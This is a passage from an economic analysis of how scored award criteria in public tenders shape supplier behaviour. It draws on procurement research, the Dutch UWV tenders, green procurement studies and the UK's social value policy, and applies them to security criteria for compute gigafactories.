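Gates also suit requirements that a buyer can judge only as met or unmet, and weaknesses that strengths elsewhere can't make up for. For example, excellent fences do little to protect a site if every administrator shares one password, but under a points system a bidder can use a high score for fencing to offset a low score for passwords.

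### How marking changes the weight

Nominal and effective weight can differ widely. Suppose security counts for 20% of the total score and price for 25%. If all bids score between 85 and 95 on security, security can change the total by at most 2 points (20% of 10). If price scores range from 60 to 100, price can change it by up to 10 points (25% of 40). Price then has five times the effective weight of security, even though their nominal weights are almost equal.

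Marks on a scored criterion can be close together either because every company improved its bid or because evaluators give even careless bids high marks. The criterion affects bidders much more in the first case, since companies have a strong reason to improve if a careless bid would score 40 and little reason if it would score 85.

Suppose evaluators in the ten-point tender score the best practice only one point above the worst. A step that would have been worth €1 million is then worth €0.1 million, and the bidder cuts its security spending from €2 million to €20,000.

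The choice of scoring formula also critically affects which bid wins, according to *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017), which compared 38 formulas for combining price and quality. One important difference is whether a formula marks each bid against a fixed scale (absolute) or against the other bids (relative).

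The gigafactory price formula is relative, because it divides the lowest price by each bidder's own. In this example, which uses the same formula, price and quality each count for half:

| Bidder | Price | Quality mark | Total if only A and B bid | Total if C also bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 million | 70 | 85 | 75 |
| B | €125 million | 88 | 84 | 76 |
| C | €80 million | 40 | – | 70 |

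Bidder A beats bidder B until bidder C enters. C comes last, but its low price narrows the gap between A's and B's price marks from 20 to 16, and B wins. C's entry also makes quality more valuable. One more quality mark would let B keep the same total score while raising its price by about €1.6 million without C in the competition, or €2 million with C in it.

Under a relative formula, a bidder can't know in advance how many points an extra euro will lose, because that depends on a rival's price. The rule of adding quality until another point costs as much as it is worth works only if each extra euro always loses the same number of points. Without that fixed rate, a company has to guess, and a cautious one may spend less on security than the criterion's weight seems to justify.

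Buyers can also score quality by comparing bids and giving the best one full marks. This keeps the scores spread out and gives companies a reason to outdo each other, but the best bid gets full marks even if every bid is insecure.

### Effort that nobody scores

Scoring one part of security can make another part worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. When the employer rewards one task, the worker gives up some of that reward by spending time on the others, and so moves effort towards whatever the employer measures.

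Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Teachers may work harder on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression. They may also cheat. In 1989, a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher passing test answers to her class to improve her performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can work better than performance pay under these conditions, even if the employer has a good measure of some of the work.

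Suppose a security team spends half its week documenting procedures and half looking for intruders. If a tender gives points for documentation, the team may move to four days of writing and one of looking. That would improve the bid but make the network less safe, which is worse than box-ticking. The problem is smaller where one job helps with the other. For example, a complete list of a company's computers helps both auditors and the people looking for intruders.

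Price is the easiest thing to measure in a tender, so strong price competition leads bidders to shift effort away from security that nobody can check. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests that the buyer could respond by putting less weight on price, even if it cannot find a good way to score security.

A buyer could also restrict what a supplier may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that rules can replace rewards where performance is hard to assess. A buyer that can't measure how carefully an operator handles remote access could ban remote access to the most sensitive systems. The case for points over gates therefore holds only for quality that the buyer can measure and enforce.

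### Evaluators with a favourite

Vague criteria also give evaluators more room to favour a bidder. *Competitive procurement with corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004) models two companies competing before an evaluator who takes bribes. The evaluator exaggerates the quality of the bid from whichever company offers the larger bribe, by up to an amount m. Without corruption, the better company always wins in the model.

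If m is no more than a third of the better company's advantage, that company still always wins. It has to cut its price to make sure, so the buyer actually benefits from the corruption. Once m is above a third, the better company's chance of winning falls to:

1/2 + advantage ÷ (6 × m)

With an advantage of €3 million, the better company wins 75% of the time if the evaluator can exaggerate by up to €2 million, and 58% of the time if the limit is €6 million. If the evaluator has enough discretion, each company wins about half the time. The better company could offer the larger bribe, but its rival can vary its mix of bribe and price unpredictably. Beating every possible mix would cost so much that the better company prefers to risk losing.

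An evaluator may also help a national champion or a former colleague without being paid. The favoured bidder then wins whenever the evaluator can exaggerate its score by more than the better bidder's lead.

Burguet and Che find that a buyer facing a corrupt evaluator should put less weight on quality, because inflated scores then do less damage, but that this also leads the winner to supply less quality. So a buyer that can't define security precisely has a good reason to give it few points, which leaves bidders little reason to improve it.

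BSE Focus' *The corruptible inspector* describes later work by Burguet in which the buyer can do best by setting a minimum and a maximum quality. This applies when most of the bribe pays for getting an inspector to cheat at all, and further exaggeration adds little to it. The buyer again gets lower quality than it would with an honest inspector.

Corruption can do more damage if the same official scores the bids and later inspects the work, because a bribe can then buy both the contract and permission to deliver less than the company promised. Celentani and Ganuza (2002) studied this case in *Corruption and competition in procurement*. Separate inspectors would make such a deal harder to keep.

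### A test on Dutch contracts

The Dutch employee insurance agency, UWV, has unintentionally tested several of these ideas. It paid private companies to help unemployed and disabled people find work, and it scored their bids on price and three measures of quality. "Reputation" was a company's past results with the same type of client. "Method" was a description of how it would help them. The third measure was the share of clients it promised to place in jobs, but the winner was not bound by that promise.

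UWV changed the weights over time while the groups of clients stayed broadly the same. *The Impact of Scoring Weights on Price and Quality Outcomes* (Koning and van de Meerendonk, 2012) used these changes to estimate how weights affected bids and results. It compared groups whose weights had changed in different ways, which removes the effect of lasting differences between easy and difficult clients. The data covered 843 tenders between 2003 and 2007, with 6,018 bids from 218 companies.

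Many companies bid repeatedly, so the researchers could also compare the same company under different weights. An improvement is behavioural if it still appears in this comparison, and otherwise comes from selection.

Koning, Kamp and van de Meerendonk (2013), in *De prijs van kwaliteit bij aanbesteding* ("The price of quality in tendering"), report what happened when UWV moved 10 percentage points of weight from price to one of the quality criteria:

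| Criterion that gained weight | Bid prices, all companies | Clients placed in work, established companies | Clients placed, same company compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised placements | +13% | No clear effect | +2.6 percentage points |
| Reputation | +7% | +3.3 percentage points | +4.0 percentage points |
| Method | +16% | +4.6 percentage points | +3.6 percentage points |

These gains are useful, given that companies placed about 37% of clients on average. They come mainly from changes in companies' behaviour, since they remain when the researchers compare each company with itself. Companies seem to have worked harder when they expected their results to count in the next tender.

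UWV paid higher prices for the improvement. The researchers calculated that extra weight on reputation would pay for itself if the average benefit payment were at least about €9,000, and extra weight on method if it were at least €20,000. The actual average was about €19,000 a year, so extra weight on reputation was clearly worth the money and extra weight on method about broke even.

The researchers concluded that unenforceable promises make poor criteria because they raised prices without improving results. But in their own estimates comparing each established company with itself, extra weight on promises was associated with more placements, though the gain was smaller than for the other two criteria.

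The results for newcomers fit the pessimistic view better. More weight on promises raised their bid prices by 37%, and neither promises nor method had a significant effect on their placements. But the placement estimates rest on only 215 observations, so a real effect could have gone undetected.

The result for method is encouraging for public compute awards, which rely heavily on written descriptions. The companies may have planned more carefully or assigned better advisers to write a stronger bid. But UWV could count how many people found work, and it used past results in its tenders, which it repeated every year or two. So an established company that wrote a good plan and then ignored it would have hurt its chances in the next round.

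The weights were also large. For established companies, reputation averaged 33% of the score and method 28%. The gigafactory item that includes security counts for 3%. A consortium that expects to win only one centre, and whose security failures may never come to light, has much less reason to do what it wrote in its bid. A closer parallel is an Italian utility that tried scoring suppliers on audited safety.

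## Do environmental criteria change firms or only pick winners?

Public buyers in the EU have scored bids on environmental criteria for more than twenty years. Economists call buying on environmental grounds "green public procurement". *Does Green Public Procurement Trigger Environmental Innovations?* (Krieger and Zipperer, 2021) describes a 2002 case in which the EU's Court of Justice let Helsinki award its bus network to a company that had offered buses with low nitrogen oxide and noise emissions. A losing bidder had objected that the law allowed economic criteria but not environmental ones.

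The winner in Helsinki may have ordered cleaner buses to get the contract, which would be a change in behaviour, or it may have owned them already, in which case the city only selected a cleaner company. Researchers can study this question more easily for the environment than for security, because companies measure emissions in tonnes and many report them every year. The two strongest studies, from Germany and the United States, suggest that winning green contracts changes some firms. But the size of the change is very uncertain, and neither study isolates the effect of giving bids points for environmental performance.

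### How often buyers score the environment

*What Influences Adoption of Green Award Criteria in a Public Contract?* (2020) searched the award criteria in more than 230,000 European contract notices from 2018 for environmental words. It found them in 9.5% of contracts, which made up 21.8% of the total value, so buyers used environmental criteria more often in large contracts. Contracts for food and transport equipment were the most likely to include them.

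Deloitte Legal's *European Commission evaluates Public Procurement Directives* gives a newer, higher figure of about 25% for the share of contracts with green criteria across 14 member states. This doesn't show that use of green criteria has more than doubled, because the two figures cover different countries and the newer one may count requirements that earn no points.

Governments can quickly raise the share of tenders that meet sustainability criteria. In Lithuania, it rose from 5% in 2020 to more than 90% in 2023, according to IISD's *Public Money, Public Value*. A ministry can rewrite its tender documents much faster than suppliers can rebuild their factories, so the spread of these criteria is a poor guide to their effect on suppliers.

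In most EU tenders, environmental performance can't earn points. Price alone decided 60.7% of the tenders in the EU's database in 2019 (Krieger, Strecke and Prüfer, 2026, *Additional Award Criteria in Public Procurement Tenders and Firms’ Innovation Performance Heterogeneity*). In 2021 the share was above 80% in eight member states (Ashton and Karamfilova, 2026, *EU public procurement legislation*, a briefing for the European Parliament). An environmental requirement in a price-only tender can only be a pass/fail test or a contract condition.

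Much less is known about the weights given to award criteria. Ashton and Karamfilova note that information on award criteria and price weighting is missing more often than before in many member states, which makes it hard to calculate a reliable average.

In a 2010 ferry contract, Norway's transport ministry gave 60% of the score to price, 34% to energy use and emissions, and 6% to innovation. It also required the ferry to be at least 15–20% more energy-efficient than the existing diesel one. The contract led to the world's first large all-electric ferry, and by 2018 its builder had received 53 more orders for the same type. In the EU gigafactory tender, by comparison, sustainability and energy efficiency count for 2% of the score. But the ferry is a single well-known success, and it is impossible to tell whether the heavy environmental weight, the strict minimum or the points for innovation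 mattered most.

### German firms that won green contracts

Krieger and Zipperer linked the EU's tender database to a survey of German firms. They read the award criteria of 4,764 contracts that surveyed firms had won between 2006 and 2015, and found environmental criteria in 242 of them. Those 242 contracts went to 94 firms.

In 2009 and 2015, the survey asked firms about environmental improvements over the previous three years. These included products that used less energy, polluted less or were easier to recycle, and changes to the firm's own production, such as its energy use, waste and use of hazardous materials. An improvement only had to be new to the firm, so adopting a rival's technology counted.

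The researchers used a form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares how the gap between two groups changes when one of them receives something the other does not. The survey averages, before any adjustment, show the idea:

| Firms | Introduced a greener product | Introduced a greener process |
|---|---|---|
| Won a green contract in the past three years | 53% | 71% |
| Won one between 2006 and 2015, but not in the past three years | 38% | 62% |
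| Won none between 2006 and 2015 | 34% | 54% |

Firms that won green tenders barely stood out in periods when they won nothing, which suggests that the tenders did more than pick firms that were already greener. The differences between the second and third rows are small enough to be chance, while firms that had recently won were well ahead on products.

After adjusting for firms' size, industry, research spending and other differences, Krieger and Zipperer estimate that winning a green contract raises a firm's chance of introducing a greener product by 20 percentage points. Contracts without green criteria had no such effect, so the extra public revenue can't explain the result. Firms that won green contracts after 2008 had been no more likely than other firms to introduce greener products by 2008.

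The estimate for production processes was 10 points, but the true value could easily be zero. Krieger and Zipperer suggest that buyers may write more criteria about products than about how firms make them.

Among firms with fewer than 250 employees, the estimated effect on products was 25 points. These firms were also 26 points more likely to name demand as a reason for their environmental improvements. For larger firms, the estimated effect on products was 11 points and not statistically significant. Both estimates for products are too imprecise to establish that small firms respond more than large ones. If they do, the reason may be that a small firm depends more on a single contract.

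Only about 35 of the 7,224 survey responses came from firms that had recently won a green contract, so the true effect on products could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. At most 851 firms answered both surveys, so the study mostly compares different firms rather than following the same ones over time.

Timing is a more serious problem. Suppose a firm launched a greener product for its private customers in 2012 and won a green tender with it in 2014. The 2015 survey would record both events, and the launch would look like an effect of the contract, even though the tender had selected a firm that had just improved for other reasons. The checks show that winners were not permanently greener, but they can't rule out this kind of recent improvement.

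The survey also relied on firms' own reports, and in 2015 an improvement that a firm described as insignificant counted as much as any other. However, a firm that improved in order to bid and then lost would be in the comparison group, which would make the effect of green criteria look smaller than it was.

### American suppliers of recycled products

*The Greener, the Better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) measured the emissions of large companies in the United States instead of asking about innovations. It examined a federal programme that covers about a sixth of federal procurement spending and applies to products that can contain recycled material. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists 61 such products, including paper, park benches and building materials. Federal agencies that buy them must choose the highest practicable recycled content, as long as price, quality,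 delivery and competition remain satisfactory.

Buyers in this programme buy a designated product, usually with a minimum recycled content, and prefer versions that contain more. They don't award points for a company's environmental record. The EPA publishes the range of recycled content available on the market, so a manufacturer can see how far it is behind the best. The agency recommends using this range because manufacturers given only a minimum may aim no higher.

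The researchers compared 356 listed companies that won at least one of these contracts with 667 that won none, using data from 2007 to 2019. They measured emission intensity, which is a company's greenhouse gas emissions divided by the value of its assets. The emissions included those from its own plants and vehicles and from generating the energy it bought.

After a company's first green contract, its emission intensity was on average about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been, with a plausible range from under 1% to about 10%. The reduction appeared in the second year and grew over time. It came mainly from the companies' own operations, which suggests they changed how they made things and not just what they sold. Because the figures cover the whole company, a manufacturer couldn't produce this result by selling its cleanest goods to the government and the rest to private customers.

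A simple example shows how such data can separate behaviour from selection. Suppose companies that never win emit 100 tonnes per million dollars of assets throughout:

| Winner's emissions per million dollars | Before first contract | After first contract |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural effect only | 100 | 95 |
| Selection effect only | 80 | 80 |
| Both | 80 | 76 |

Chiappinelli and colleagues found no sign of a difference between future winners and other companies before the first contract, and concluded that the programme does not select greener firms. That conclusion is probably too strong, because their method measures each company's emissions against its own level just before the first contract, which cancels out any constant gap between winners and others. The method would show no difference before the first contract in any of the three cases in the table.

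The test shows that winners were not already improving faster than other companies. This makes it more credible that the environmental criteria changed companies' behaviour, but the programme may also have selected cleaner companies.

The green contracts also seem too small to make a company change its factories. The average winner earned about $13 million a year from them, or about 0.04% of its $31 billion annual revenue. A few winners may have depended on the programme much more, and emission intensity did fall further among those with above-median green revenue (13%, against 4.6% for the rest). Recycled products may also have appealed to private customers. Winners' spending on research and development rose relative to revenue after the first contract, which fits either explanation.

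Growth might explain part of the result. Winners were larger than other companies and already on a different growth path before their first contract. If a company's assets grow faster than its emissions, its emission intensity falls even without cleaner technology.

The estimate for total emissions was a fall of 21%, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly half to a rise of about a fifth. The 5% result also depends on an adjustment for differences between sectors. Without that adjustment, the estimate is slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

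### Swedish cleaners and Swedish farmland

Green criteria can also affect who bids. Lundberg, Marklund, Strömbäck and Sundström studied this in 337 Swedish procurements of cleaning services from 2009 and 2010, which attracted 4,699 bids. Authorities set criteria including eco-labelled cleaning products, low-emission vehicles and an environmental management system, meaning procedures for tracking and reducing a company's environmental impact. Bids had to meet many of these criteria to be considered.

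The researchers reasoned that a demanding criterion should deter some companies from bidding, because those with dirtier methods would have to pay to meet it. If just as many companies bid as before, the criterion probably requires nothing they weren't already doing.

Most criteria had little effect on who bid. The main exception was requiring an environmental management system, which led to fewer bids and more disqualifications. Rules on chemicals didn't deter bidders but got more of them disqualified, perhaps because companies didn't understand the requirements. Eco-label requirements made companies more likely to bid, presumably because those that already used labelled products saw an advantage.

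*What Influences Adoption of Green Award Criteria in a Public Contract?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that green procurement in this market "was not effective as an environmental policy instrument". Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because they observed bids, not which products cleaners used, and a criterion might deter no bidders because every company can meet it by making a cheap but useful change.

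Authorities announced monitoring of environmental performance in only 10% of the procurements. In the rest, a company had little reason to expect anyone to check which products its cleaners used.

Two of the same economists reached a more favourable result for food. Krieger and Zipperer report that Lindström, Lundberg and Marklund found that public purchases of organic food in Sweden increased both the area of organic farmland and its share of all farmland. Most of the farmers would not have needed to read a tender, because a school kitchen that has to serve organic food passes the demand to its wholesaler, which passes it to farms.

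Krieger and Zipperer cite a similar case from California, where Simcoe and Toffel found that green standards for public buildings increased private demand for green building.

Organic food criteria have advantages that most cleaning criteria lack. "Organic" has a legal definition in the EU, and outside inspectors certify the farms, so a caterer can't meet the requirement just by describing its commitment to organic farming. Public kitchens also buy food all year, so a farmer who converts a field can expect the demand to last.

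### Longer lists of criteria

Two studies from ZEW, a German economic research institute, suggest some caution about adding a separate criterion for each good practice a buyer wants to reward, though they concern new products in general and not environmental ones.

Firms have little reason to offer a buyer something better when they can win only by being cheapest. *Public Procurement Can Hinder Innovation* (Krieger, Pruefer and Strecke, 2024) examines German firms that had won tenders decided by price alone. These firms were 5.4 percentage points less likely to introduce new or improved products than they would otherwise have been. They also earned 10.6% less from such products and 3.2% more from established ones.

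The 2026 study tested whether longer lists of award criteria increase innovation. It used 15,623 annual observations of German firms from 2012 to 2019 and compared each firm with itself in different years. Innovation rose with the length of the list up to roughly six words and then fell. Between 18.5% and 27.4% of winners of tenders with additional criteria were beyond that length, depending on the measure of innovation.

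The study's rounded estimates imply that firms winning price-only tenders were 7 percentage points less likely to introduce a new product than firms that had won no public contracts. At the best list length, winners would be about one point more likely to do so, which is roughly level with those firms.

Krieger and colleagues suggest that long lists make bids more expensive to prepare, leave firms unsure how evaluators will mark their bids, and draw attention towards formal requirements. They did not observe these effects directly and do not claim that longer lists cause less innovation. Buyers may use long lists for complicated contracts in which firms have less freedom to innovate.

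Word counts are also a rough measure, because a single word such as "environment" could cover a dozen demands, and one precise criterion may take ten words.

Ashton and Karamfilova cite the European Court of Auditors, which found that the average number of bidders in EU procurement fell between 2011 and 2021 and that awards with only one bidder became more common. Many of these contracts had no green criteria, so the criteria are not an obvious cause of the decline. The Swedish study is more informative because it compares tenders in one industry, where most criteria made little difference.

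Small and medium-sized firms do not seem to have won less work as green criteria spread. They won 71% of contracts above the EU's publication thresholds between 2017 and 2024, up from 64% before 2014, and their share of the value rose from 47% to 55%. The auditors, using different data, found no general improvement in small firms' access. Neither result separates the effect of green criteria from that of other changes in procurement rules over the same years.

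In the Swedish cleaning data, larger companies were more likely to bid in general, but most green criteria affected large and small companies alike. Eco-label criteria seemed to attract mainly smaller companies.

Even so, a buyer that wants its criteria to change how firms behave has a particular reason to keep the cost of bidding low. If the German results are right, small firms improve most when they win a green contract. They are also the least able to pay a consultant to prepare a long application, so a buyer that requires one could drive away the bidders its criteria would have affected most.

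### What carries over to security

The average winner in the American programme received almost 22 green contracts a year, so a company that improved its products could use the improvement in many contracts. A consortium competing to build one of a few gigafactories bids only once. The closest substitutes for repeated contracts are Phase 2 funding that depends on the consortium's record, or regular purchases of computing time from operators that have to compete each year.

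Good security consists largely of processes, such as removing old accounts and installing software fixes. The German study found no clear effect on processes, but the American results suggest that companies changed their operations.

Requiring a change might affect firms more than rewarding one. Krieger and Zipperer cite two studies of contracts that explicitly required something new. Ghisetti found that manufacturers that won such contracts were 11 percentage points more likely to adopt a sustainable production technology within a year. Stojčić and colleagues found a 23-point increase in new or improved processes of all kinds among firms in eight Central and Eastern European countries. A computing tender could require an operator to introduce a particular control, such as hardware keys for every administrator, instead of giving points for a good general approach.

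The American study measured emissions across the whole company, an approach that is also worth copying. An operator could satisfy a security criterion by moving its best engineers from other customers' work to the public part of a centre. Records from the public part alone would then show an improvement, even if the operator as a whole had become no more careful.

However, average improvements are worth less in security than in emissions. An intruder can still get in after a company fixes 5% of the flaws in its network, by using one of the others, whereas every tonne in a 5% emissions cut helps the climate. Unlike emissions, attackers also adapt to what the company does by looking for whatever it has neglected.

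Serious breaches are too rare to replace emissions as the outcome measured in this kind of study. Suppose a centre run with ordinary care has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, and better practice halves that chance. Over five years, seven ordinary centres would have about a one-in-six chance of having no breaches, compared with about two in five for seven careful centres. Exactly one breach would be slightly more likely among the careful centres (37%) than among the ordinary ones (31%), because the ordinary ones would more often have two or more.

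Nobody could judge a tender's security criteria from figures like these, even if operators discovered and reported every breach. A researcher would do better to measure practice, such as how many days each operator takes to install an urgent fix. Every centre would produce that figure many times a year, even without a breach.

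## How do scored promises turn into box-ticking?

Most award criteria score promises, because the bidder has not started the work. The United Kingdom has unusually long experience of what happens to these promises after the award. Since 2021, its central government has scored bidders on "social value", meaning benefits to society beyond the goods or services it buys, such as apprenticeships for local people or lower carbon emissions.

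A 2012 law had only required public authorities to consider such benefits when they planned to buy services. The later policy required departments to give social value at least 10% of the total score in new procurements from 1 January 2021, according to Clifford Chance's *UK central government bodies required to take account of social value* (2020). The current rules, in the UK Government's *Guide to using the PPN002 Social Value Model* (2025), keep that minimum. Under the Procurement Act 2023, award criteria must also relate to the contract and be proportionate to its cost and complexity. A new version of the rules will raise the weight to 20% for larger contracts on 1 January 2027.

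### A better plan for fewer apprentices

Suppose a department buying IT support asks bidders how they will train people for the work. Each bidder describes its method, sets out a plan and states how many apprentices it will take on. Officials score the method and the plan. They write the number into the contract but give it no marks, because under the guide "volumes are not evaluated". The UK Government's *Guidance on applying Outcome 2 of the Social Value Model*, written for digital and technology contracts, has the same rule.

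A bidder that offers four apprentices and an excellent plan can therefore outscore one that offers 40 and a fairly good plan. The extra 36 apprentices would cost money and become a contractual obligation but earn no marks, so a company that wants to win cheaply should design a small programme and describe it very well.

The British rule against scoring the numbers probably does some good, because scoring them would favour large companies and tempt every bidder to exaggerate. The Dutch employment agency paid higher prices when it gave more weight to promises it could not enforce. But the British rule also means that the score leaves out the numbers, which are the easiest part of a promise to check, and covers the part that depends most on writing.

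A well-written answer can be worth a lot of money to a bidder. The guide points departments to a method that divides a bid's price by its quality score out of 100, and the lowest price per point wins. Suppose a £10 million bid scores 80 for quality, including five of the ten marks for social value, so it costs £125,000 per point. With all ten marks it would score 85, and the bidder could charge £10.625 million at the same price per point. The better answer is worth £625,000, far more than a company would pay someone to write it. If social value carried 20 marks and the bidder went from ten to 20, the better answer would be worth £1.25 million.

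Departments may not score a supplier's general corporate policies. This stops a company from earning marks with a polished report on its social responsibility, but also makes it hard to reward something the company does well for all its customers. techUK's *Improving Social Value in Technology Procurement* (2023), a study by the technology industry's trade association, describes a large company that could not bid for one contract because the buyer wanted an exact cut in carbon emissions from that contract alone. More than 70% of the 124 members techUK surveyed said this contract-by-contract approach led to small, tactical efforts instead of larger, longer-term investment. Earlier techUK research had found that some suppliers reduced their wider commitments to fit the rules.

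Security is likely to have the same problem. A company often uses one system to install software fixes for all its customers, so improving that system may do more good than adding a special measure for one public contract. But if the buyer can score only measures specific to its contract, bidders will offer more of those.

### The people who write the bids

Companies differ greatly in how well they can answer these questions. In techUK's survey, larger companies rated their understanding of how to respond at 7.6 on average on a scale of one to ten, while small and medium-sized companies rated theirs at 5.6. In another techUK survey, of smaller technology firms only, 73.1% had difficulty drawing up social value commitments, although they were confident they could do the work itself.

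Suppliers have an interest in lighter requirements, so a trade association's survey may overstate the problem. But the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, describes a similar imbalance in *Public procurement in the national interest* (2026). It reports that larger firms that bid frequently tend to employ specialists who know the procedures and vocabulary and can supply information on a wide range of criteria. Smaller firms that are short of credit cannot afford such specialists. A criterion scored this way may therefore favour companies with good bid writers, which is not what the buyer wanted.

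Some requirements also put honest bidders at a disadvantage. A small firm told techUK that a buyer had asked it to employ former prisoners in a field where staff needed security clearance, which former prisoners had no realistic chance of getting. The firm thought officials monitored very little, and said that social value had come to seem like a "tick-box exercise". An honest bidder would have to explain the clearance problem and might lose marks, while a less scrupulous one could promise to try, especially if it also expected little monitoring.

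Poor feedback makes it harder for losing bidders to improve anything except their wording. In the survey, 65.5% disagreed that the government gave unsuccessful bidders robust and constructive feedback on social value. A company told only that it scored six out of ten will probably hire a better writer, but one told that evaluators doubted its plan because nobody supervised its last apprentices might appoint a supervisor. Under the current guide, departments must send losing bidders a summary that covers the social value criteria, which could help if it is specific enough.

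### After the signature

Once a department has chosen a winner, it should write the winner's promises into the contract and monitor them. It can make a promise a key performance indicator (KPI), a target against which it regularly rates the supplier. The current guide encourages but doesn't require departments to set at least one KPI for social value. However, *Government* (Bryant, 2026), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, states that departments must publish four KPIs for every contract above £5 million, including at least one on social value.

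Where a department does set a KPI, it rates the supplier against the supplier's own target. A company that promised two apprentices and hired two is rated "good", while one that promised 20 and hired 15 gets a lower rating despite training more people. So bidders lose no marks for modest promises and look better afterwards for having made them.

Many promises seem to get little attention after the award. In 2025 the government consulted on making a social value KPI compulsory, and 70% of the 784 respondents to that question agreed, according to the Cabinet Office's *Public Procurement* (2026). Many commented that authorities did not always rigorously monitor or measure promises later. Public authorities were the largest group of respondents to the consultation, so this was not only a complaint from suppliers.

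In December 2023, Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, said it had found no evidence of government consistently using its purchasing power to make a difference on jobs, climate change or supplier diversity, The Independent reported. *A framework for place based social value delivery*, from the Government Outcomes Lab at Oxford University, argues that most authorities still cannot show whether their contracts deliver measurable outcomes, after more than a decade of social value policies.

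The government's commercial service disagrees. Central departments have had to report on their suppliers' commitments since March 2023, and a corporate report by the UK Government describes the results as "strong delivery". That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check it. techUK found in 2023 that nobody had published an assessment of what the commitments had achieved. The UK Government's *Key Performance Indicators for Governments Most Important Contracts* gives some performance data, but it covers at most four indicators per contract and warns readers not to treat them as a full assessment of the supplier.

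Suppliers may have kept their promises, but without evidence the next buyer may be unable to tell those that did from those that forgot. This gives suppliers less reason to keep their promises. The Swedish cleaning contracts had the same weakness, since few of them came with announced monitoring.

### One council's figures

Local councils are outside the central policy, and some publish more. Gloucestershire County Council's *Measuring the Impact of Social Value* compares promises with delivery. The council scores the size of a bidder's promises and the evidence behind them, and uses standard values to convert each activity into pounds. Suppliers have promised almost £99 million of social value since 2022. By April 2025 they had delivered about £21 million, or 21.56% of what they promised.

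Many of the contracts were at an early stage, so this may not be as poor as it looks. If the council had signed contracts at a steady rate for three years, the average contract would be 18 months old. Assuming an even pace of delivery, suppliers on five-year contracts should have delivered 30% by that point and would be well behind. If the contracts lasted eight years, suppliers should have delivered 19% and would be slightly ahead. No one can tell which is closer to the truth unless the council publishes what was due by April 2025.

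Even if suppliers delivered everything they promised, that would not prove they had changed what they do. One of the council's measures counts local people "employed or retained", so a company can earn credit for keeping staff it never planned to dismiss. Another counts spending with small local businesses, which a local builder might have used anyway. Measures on the local economy account for £12.5 million of the value delivered so far, compared with about £60,000 for community projects. The council can use these figures to check whether a supplier kept its promises, but it would need to know what the supplier did before the contract to tell whether the promises made any difference.

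### Higher weights and a threat of exclusion

In April 2026 the government told the House of Commons that social value had too often become "a mere tick-box exercise", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Procurement Strategy* (2026). Its new rules, in the UK Government's *The Social Value Model* (2026), cover central government contracts worth at least £1 million:

| | Contracts of £1–5 million | Contracts of £5 million or more |
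|---|---|---|
| Minimum weight of social value | 10% | 20% |
| Social value KPI | Encouraged as one way to monitor promises | At least one required, with published results |

Departments can also take poor results on these KPIs into account when considering whether they have grounds to exclude a supplier from future tenders. The minister responsible, Haigh (2026), added in a letter to two parliamentary committees that departments will have to set delivery targets on jobs and skills for major programmes and for contracts in priority industries.

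Publishing results and possibly excluding suppliers directly address the neglect of promises after the award. A supplier that depends on government work now has more to lose by breaking a promise. But the threat is fairly weak because departments can choose to ignore poor results. It could also make bidders more cautious, because if officials still ignore how many apprentices bidders promise when scoring bids, the safest response is to promise even fewer.

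Doubling the weight could increase both kinds of response, because it makes both a real training programme and a well-written description of a weak one more valuable to a bidder. Many people who supported a 10% minimum in the government's consultation warned against a higher one because it would give an advantage to larger organisations, which have more resources to devote to social value.

The new rules will also reward some companies for what they already do. Bidders can earn points for retaining jobs as well as creating them, and the Cabinet Office plans guidance on how to count "existing, inherent social value". This is reasonable if the aim is to favour companies that are good for their communities. But it will make the policy's effect on behaviour harder to see, because a company could score well and deliver everything it promised without changing what it does.

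### Points for more than price in offshore wind

Governments that auction sites for offshore wind farms have tried to make non-price criteria more concrete. Germany's 2023 rules for sites the state had already surveyed gave 60 of 100 points to the bidder's payment and ten each to four other criteria: the use of clean energy in making the turbines, the amount of electricity sold through long-term contracts, the effect of the foundations on noise and the seabed, and training.

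The training score depended on the ratio of apprentices to employees, so a company could not raise it by better describing its commitment to young people. A company could still improve the ratio by hiring apprentices and supervising them poorly, but it would at least have to hire them, which a written plan does not guarantee.

Together, the four criteria could in theory change a bid's score by 40 points. But if every bidder planned to use the same quiet foundations, for example, the ten points for foundations would not affect the ranking.

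The Netherlands went further in 2022, when it auctioned two sites in the Hollandse Kust West area. It capped the financial offer at €50 million per site and gave great weight to ecology at one site and to integration with the energy system at the other. Once several bidders offer the maximum, price can no longer separate them, so the award depends on the quality of their plans.

Ecowende, a joint venture of Shell and Eneco, won the ecology site with a plan that included wider gaps between turbines to give birds a corridor. Anyone can check the gaps on a map, but it will take years of monitoring to learn whether fewer birds die. An operator could build exactly what it promised without achieving the benefit that won it the site. Promises about energy systems carry a different risk, because a plant that makes hydrogen from wind power also needs pipelines and customers that the winner doesn't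 control.

Governments can ask for these promises only while companies want the sites. In August 2025 nobody bid for two German sites that the government offered under its points system, so the quality criteria had no effect on anyone's behaviour that month. The criteria were probably not the main reason for the lack of bids, since the industry mainly blamed rising costs and the financial risk that the auction left with developers.

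The EU's Net-Zero Industry Act, adopted in 2024, made non-price criteria a regular part of auctions for renewable energy. From 30 December 2025, member states have to apply them to at least 30% of the capacity they auction each year, or to six gigawatts. The act treats the criteria in two ways:

- Responsible business conduct, cyber and data security, and the ability to deliver the project fully and on time are gates.
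- Sustainability and resilience, which includes avoiding dependence on a single foreign supplier, can be either gates or award criteria. As award criteria, each must have a weight of at least 5%, and together they must have 15–30%.

With the cybersecurity gate, evaluators don't have to rank security plans by how convincing they sound. But the gate is unlikely to change what companies do unless someone tests whether they meet the standard, instead of relying on the companies' own statements.

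### When good writing costs almost nothing

A detailed written plan that fitted the buyer's needs used to be some evidence that a bidder was careful and interested, even if nobody checked it, because writing one took days of work and some knowledge of the subject. Language models can now write such a plan in minutes.

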